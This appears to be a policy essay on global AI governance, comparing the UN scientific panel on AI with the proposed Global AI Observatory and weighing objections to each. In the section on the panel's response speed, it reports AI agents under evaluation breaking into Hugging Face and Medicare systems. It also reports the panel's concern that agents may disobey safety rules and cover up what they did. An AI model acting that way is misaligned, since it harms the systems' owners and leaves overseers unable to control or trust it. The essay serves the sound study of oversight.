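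The panel reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. These companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they had not.

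The panel cited two conflicting results on jobs. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen a relative decline in employment of roughly 15 per cent, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so part of the difference could come from what the researchers measured.

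The panel also described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it arrives it may be too late. It listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI helps terrorists and other private actors to develop chemical or biological weapons
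- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses
- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, standards and other governance tools work in practice
- how AI affects people's autonomy and the cohesion of societies over time

More research may settle some of these questions, such as the effect on productivity, but others need new data. For instance, the panel noted that there is no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects across its whole life cycle, and a review of published studies can't supply one. GAIO's shared data was supposed to fill this kind of gap.

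### How quickly the panel can respond

The panel's first thematic brief was a better test of its speed. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July. The panel released its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

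The analysis therefore appeared roughly seven to twelve weeks after the incident ended, whereas the IPCC's minimum review periods alone take 22 weeks. The panel saved time by publishing an "advance unedited version", and it did not have to submit the brief to any government. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Council on Foreign Relations noted that thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

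The brief offers two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind. The more worrying one is that current training methods may lead agents to pursue their own goals, deliberately disobey safety rules and cover up what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem.

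Seven to twelve weeks is fast for an international scientific body, but the panel could respond only to incidents that had been made public. The Medicare breach, also by an OpenAI agent, happened in June but did not become public until two days after the brief came out. An incident database with a duty to report might have brought the two cases together.

The panel has also issued a less urgent brief on how countries can build their ability to use and govern AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, China urged it to treat this as a core issue. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary that the UN Innovation Network listed on 20 November, reports that countries can benefit without developing the most advanced models. Applications designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already helped. The summary also reports that some models' safety protections are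 easier to bypass in languages with little training data, and that countries can check this themselves using test sets written with native speakers.

### Which of GAIO's tasks the panel covers

UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". GAIO would not have been a regulator either, but it would have done much more than review research.

| GAIO's task | In the panel's mandate? | What the panel does |
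|---|---|---|
| Incident database | No | Analyses some incidents in briefs and refers to databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Registry of crucial AI systems | No | Nothing comparable |
| Shared data on spending, uses and so on | In part | Reports figures that others have published |
| Studies of AI's effects | Yes | Assesses research on jobs, health, education and other fields |
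| Policy options and model laws | No | Discusses types of governance tools and plans a brief on whether they work |
| Annual report | Yes, though without a duty to forecast | Published a preliminary report in July 2026; the next report is due for the dialogue in May 2027 |

Of the proposed tasks, the panel fully covers the studies and most of the annual report. It can provide shared data only where others have collected the figures. Its graph of AI models' test scores, for example, uses data from Epoch AI, a research group. The General Assembly could widen the panel's mandate, but a registry or an incident database would need permanent staff and a steady budget, and the panel lacks the money and powers for either.

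The panel cannot make prescriptions, but it still has some room to make suggestions. Its *Preliminary Report* called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which is almost a recommendation. The panel clearly cannot draft laws. The closest provision in the resolution encourages UN agencies to give countries "tailored assistance" to build their AI capacity.

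Governments and universities would have been members of GAIO, whereas the panel's only members are its 40 experts. They may consult outsiders informally, but the resolution provides for neither the thousands of contributors nor the whistleblower rewards that Mulgan and his co-authors wanted. This makes the panel simpler to run and helps explain how it produced a report within five months.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

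On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. Mulgan and his co-authors had made much the same case for their database. Xinhua does not mention a body that would collect reports of these incidents.

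The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

The next day he told the Security Council that the scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence, that the Global Dialogue gives each of them a voice, and that countries "must use them to build effective cooperation" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted this cooperation to lead to common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. Verification would go well beyond the panel's mandate, and beyond GAIO's too, since the observatory would have had no power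 to inspect anything.

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes, so he will not be in charge of the follow-up. His deadline falls in November 2027, six months after the second Global Dialogue and during the session in which the General Assembly may decide whether to keep the panel.

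## The argument for the observatory and the objections to it

Mulgan and colleagues wrote a short article, not a formal argument, but their case for the observatory rests on four premises:

1. Governments know too little about AI, partly because developers keep important work secret.
2. Countries need shared knowledge before they can regulate AI seriously.
3. A body like the IPCC can supply that knowledge, and can stay legitimate by keeping to facts.
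4. States and companies will take part, because nobody gains from AI that is out of control.

The claim about ignorance has held up best since 2023, and the claim that states and companies would take part has held up worst.

### Whether governments know too little

Mulgan and his co-authors wrote that no institution existed to advise the world on AI, but in the same text they said that governments, companies and the OECD were already doing some of the work. In the same month, Ho and colleagues described the OECD, the ITU and the Global Partnership on AI as early attempts to build consensus on AI's opportunities and risks.

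Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argued for strengthening organisations like these before founding new ones. They warned that each new institution risks diluting the authority of the others. For example, several bodies already write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the one that suits it. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap source of expert guidance, perhaps with a mandate from the G20, which had already delegated work on international tax to the OECD. *International AI Institutions* noted that governments often prefer using existing organisations to founding new ones.

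Mulgan and his co-authors had already answered that the existing efforts were unconnected and that none had enough influence. Roberts and his co-authors would agree, but the two groups differ over whether a new body would connect these efforts or become one more of them. Mulgan and his co-authors themselves complained that the UN had created many digital committees "with grand titles" and little effect, which is a reason to fear that the observatory would become another. It could have connected the existing efforts only if the OECD and others had agreed to pool their data, and the proposal gave them little incentive to do so.

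Governments' ignorance about AI is hard to dispute. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that assurance of AI safety still depends largely on "developer goodwill". It also reported that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of how to govern it. An observatory could have helped these governments by pooling specialists to explain what was already public. It could have done much less about company secrecy, since neither it nor an enlarged OECD could force companies to disclose anything.

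### Whether regulation has to wait for shared knowledge

Mulgan and his co-authors argue that it is "impossible to sensibly regulate what governments don't understand" and that shared knowledge is "the necessary condition" for countries to decide their own priorities. António Guterres made nearly the same point when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand."

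The premise is false if taken literally. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and China has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, all without a global observatory. Mulgan and Siddarth described the European and Chinese rules in their Noema essay, shortly before calling the observatory a necessary condition for "more serious regulation". They could reply that those rules are not serious or sensible enough to count, but that would nearly make the premise true by definition.

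A weaker claim, that better knowledge leads to better rules, is much easier to defend. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by intended use and included no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them during negotiations, and revised them heavily after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020, so a competent forecaster could have pointed out the gap.

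Shared knowledge may matter more for agreements between countries than for national laws. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, called it a precondition for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though no guarantee of cooperation. But many disputes about AI are not about facts, and an incident database would not settle them. For example, every G20 country has endorsed the principle that AI should be fair. As Roberts and colleagues pointed out, the EU took this to mean banning facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

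Waiting for knowledge can also mean acting too late, which is the UN AI panel's evidence dilemma. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explained why this is hard to avoid. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes because none has happened. The model is also meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence, but few are well documented. Researchers can also test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

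The dilemma is a reason not to postpone regulation until the facts are known. It also supports starting an incident database early, since nobody can reliably reconstruct years of unrecorded near misses. The UN AI panel considers the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests responses that include tracking how systems behave after release.

Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty, and in the 1992 UN climate convention, two years after the IPCC's first report, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The observatory proposal included no such safeguard, so a company that wanted to delay regulation could have quoted the proposal's "necessary condition" to support its case.

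### Whether an IPCC for AI could supply the facts

Huw Roberts doubted that the field was ready, arguing that the IPCC followed "almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments", while researchers still disagree sharply about some of AI's risks. His objection has weakened since the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel both produced their first results within months, without decades of groundwork. But publishing a report quickly is easier than persuading governments to rely on it, and Mulgan and Siddarth acknowledged that the IPCC had taken decades to win its legitimacy. Roberts and his co-authors later accepted that a UN body of experts would be desirable and doubted mainly that governments could create one, but they were too pessimistic, as governments did create the UN AI panel.

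Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised a harder problem, which is that people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have rich data and understand the main mechanisms well. Aviation offers one possible solution. Jackson and colleagues describe how NASA came to run a confidential reporting system because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Pouget and colleagues suggested similar intermediaries for AI, which would remove sensitive details before publication. This could work well for incident reports but would probably work less well for tests of unreleased models, because competitors might learn what a company was building even from an anonymous summary.

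Ho and his co-authors expected their proposed commission to struggle with future risks and attempts to politicise its work. Maas and Villalobos added that such a body might provoke disputes among scientists instead of building consensus. Such disputes need not be a failure if the body reports them openly. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, for example, recorded an objection from Ireland's representative that its tone was too negative.

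Consensus can also make a report too cautious. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that the IPCC's need for agreement had exposed it to political pressure, and that it had tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected an AI equivalent to face similar pressure from developers and governments. The IPCC's record is mixed. Its early reports underestimated how fast Arctic sea ice would shrink, but its projections of average temperature have held up fairly well. The UN AI panel, whose reports do not need government approval, has drawn the opposite complaint from some critics, who say it gives catastrophic risks too much space.

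### Whether keeping to facts is enough

Mulgan and his co-authors hoped the observatory would earn legitimacy by keeping to facts, but they also wanted it to offer model laws, which put that legitimacy at risk. A government that disliked a draft law on access to AI models, for example, would have had a reason to distrust the incident data used to support it.

Even a body that drafts no laws has to choose its terms and topics. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objected to the UN AI panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio argued that the panel had tried to be neutral but produced a definition with political effects, because policies based on it might overlook developers' responsibility. He has a point about the definition, but he overstates its effect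 on the report. The panel wrote elsewhere that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

The sharper dispute of 2026 concerns the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked how the panel protects itself from states, donors and companies. They noted that it had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it had not published its members' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review such declarations in confidence. Tucker and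 colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Governments had argued about how independent the panel should be from states when they negotiated its terms. In an account for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, said his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and to have more say in nominating experts. He said richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution let the panel write its own rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of governments decides those rules at the IPCC. When the United Nations appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

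Most governments agreed on the need to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work mainly for large American ones. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties do not prove that anyone softened a finding, and four days before the article appeared, the panel had published its brief on the breach by OpenAI's agents, warning that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But readers should not have to judge a panel's independence from how harsh its conclusions sound, and publishing members' interests and donors' conditions would take little effort.

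Tucker and colleagues also found it inconsistent that the panel warned against developers' tests of their own models but relied on evidence from developers or sources close to them for its claims about AI's capabilities. This is only partly fair, because the panel used Epoch AI's test scores and an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of how fast AI agents are improving. Both groups are outside the companies, but outsiders often depend on developers for access, and the panel could have explained how it allowed for that. A GAIO without the power to demand data would have faced the same criticism.

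### Whether states and companies would take part

Mulgan and his co-authors' "fundamental case" for the observatory was that no country will benefit from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens. That is probably true, but it does not mean that every country will join a body meant to prevent that danger. The observatory's reports would have been public, so a government could have read them without contributing anything. A government might also have worried more about losing a technological lead than about a danger everyone shares.

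The United States gave similar reasons when it objected to the UN AI panel in February 2026. Its representative appealed to national sovereignty and called the panel and its dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The United States raised this objection even though the panel keeps to facts and has no power to regulate.

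The comparisons with climate and disease have also weakened since 2023, because a shared interest in avoiding disaster has not kept the United States in the IPCC or the World Health Organization. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the country to leave the IPCC and 65 other international organisations. In the same month it completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, the main international body for controlling dangerous pathogens.

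China has sounded more favourable to UN bodies, but it also treats AI as a competition. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls had damaged the prospects for cooperation. Roberts and his co-authors argued that talk of an arms race worsens such distrust.

An assessment body can continue without a major power. The IPCC's authors can still review American research, and observer organisations can still nominate American scientists. Monitoring is more vulnerable to such an absence. According to the panel's July report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Without help from the American and Chinese governments, a registry would have had to rely on voluntary disclosure for most of the important systems.

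Every AI developer would benefit if its competitors reported their failures, but the first company to report its own risks lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Mulgan and his co-authors wanted to persuade the major businesses that their attempts to control the agenda were "unlikely to survive for long". Three years later, those businesses still decide most of what outsiders learn about their models. Legal protection for honest reports would help, as Jackson and her co-authors suggested, but only governments can provide it.

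This premise is most likely to hold if a few large markets require the disclosure that the observatory could not. The EU can make disclosure a condition of selling AI in Europe, and could pass some of the information on to an international body. It would not need American consent to do this, though the United States might retaliate. The requirement would also miss many models that companies use only internally.

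### Two ways to repair the design

Pouget, Dennis and their co-authors concluded in 2024 that no single institution could do everything people wanted from an IPCC for AI. Involving every government builds support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects the quality of the work but excludes the newest information, much of which companies own. They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems, hosted by the OECD, the International Science Council or a network of national AI safety institutes. The two groups could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

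Dividing the work like this would have helped GAIO. It could have studied jobs and education at the pace of governments while assessing new models faster. The two reports that now exist, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI panel's, are not the two that Pouget and his co-authors recommended. Independent scientists control both, and neither gives governments the close involvement that was supposed to win their support. Pouget and his co-authors had warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN might give too little attention to advanced AI, but complaints about the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk suggest that this has not happened so far.

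Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine political support and scientific independence in one body. They proposed a council of 40 states elected by the UN General Assembly and a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The experts would write an annual report. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority. Companies would advise through a separate council.

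This design addresses a weakness of the IPCC, where a single government can delay agreement on a sentence, by requiring 27 states to agree to any change. But approving the whole report would also require 27 states, so 14 could block it. The rule against industry ties would have kept the four company employees off the expert committee, although each working group could have included up to three people with such ties. The General Assembly instead chose a single panel of experts with no council of states.

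The council would hardly have satisfied the United States, which would have had one vote in 40 on a body it considered beyond the UN's competence. The council also would not have made companies open their files. Morse and her co-authors hoped that regular meetings would make companies more willing to share what they know, and Pouget and his co-authors hoped that trusted intermediaries would do the same. Both groups improved on GAIO's plan for turning evidence into a report that governments might accept, but still relied largely on companies for the evidence.
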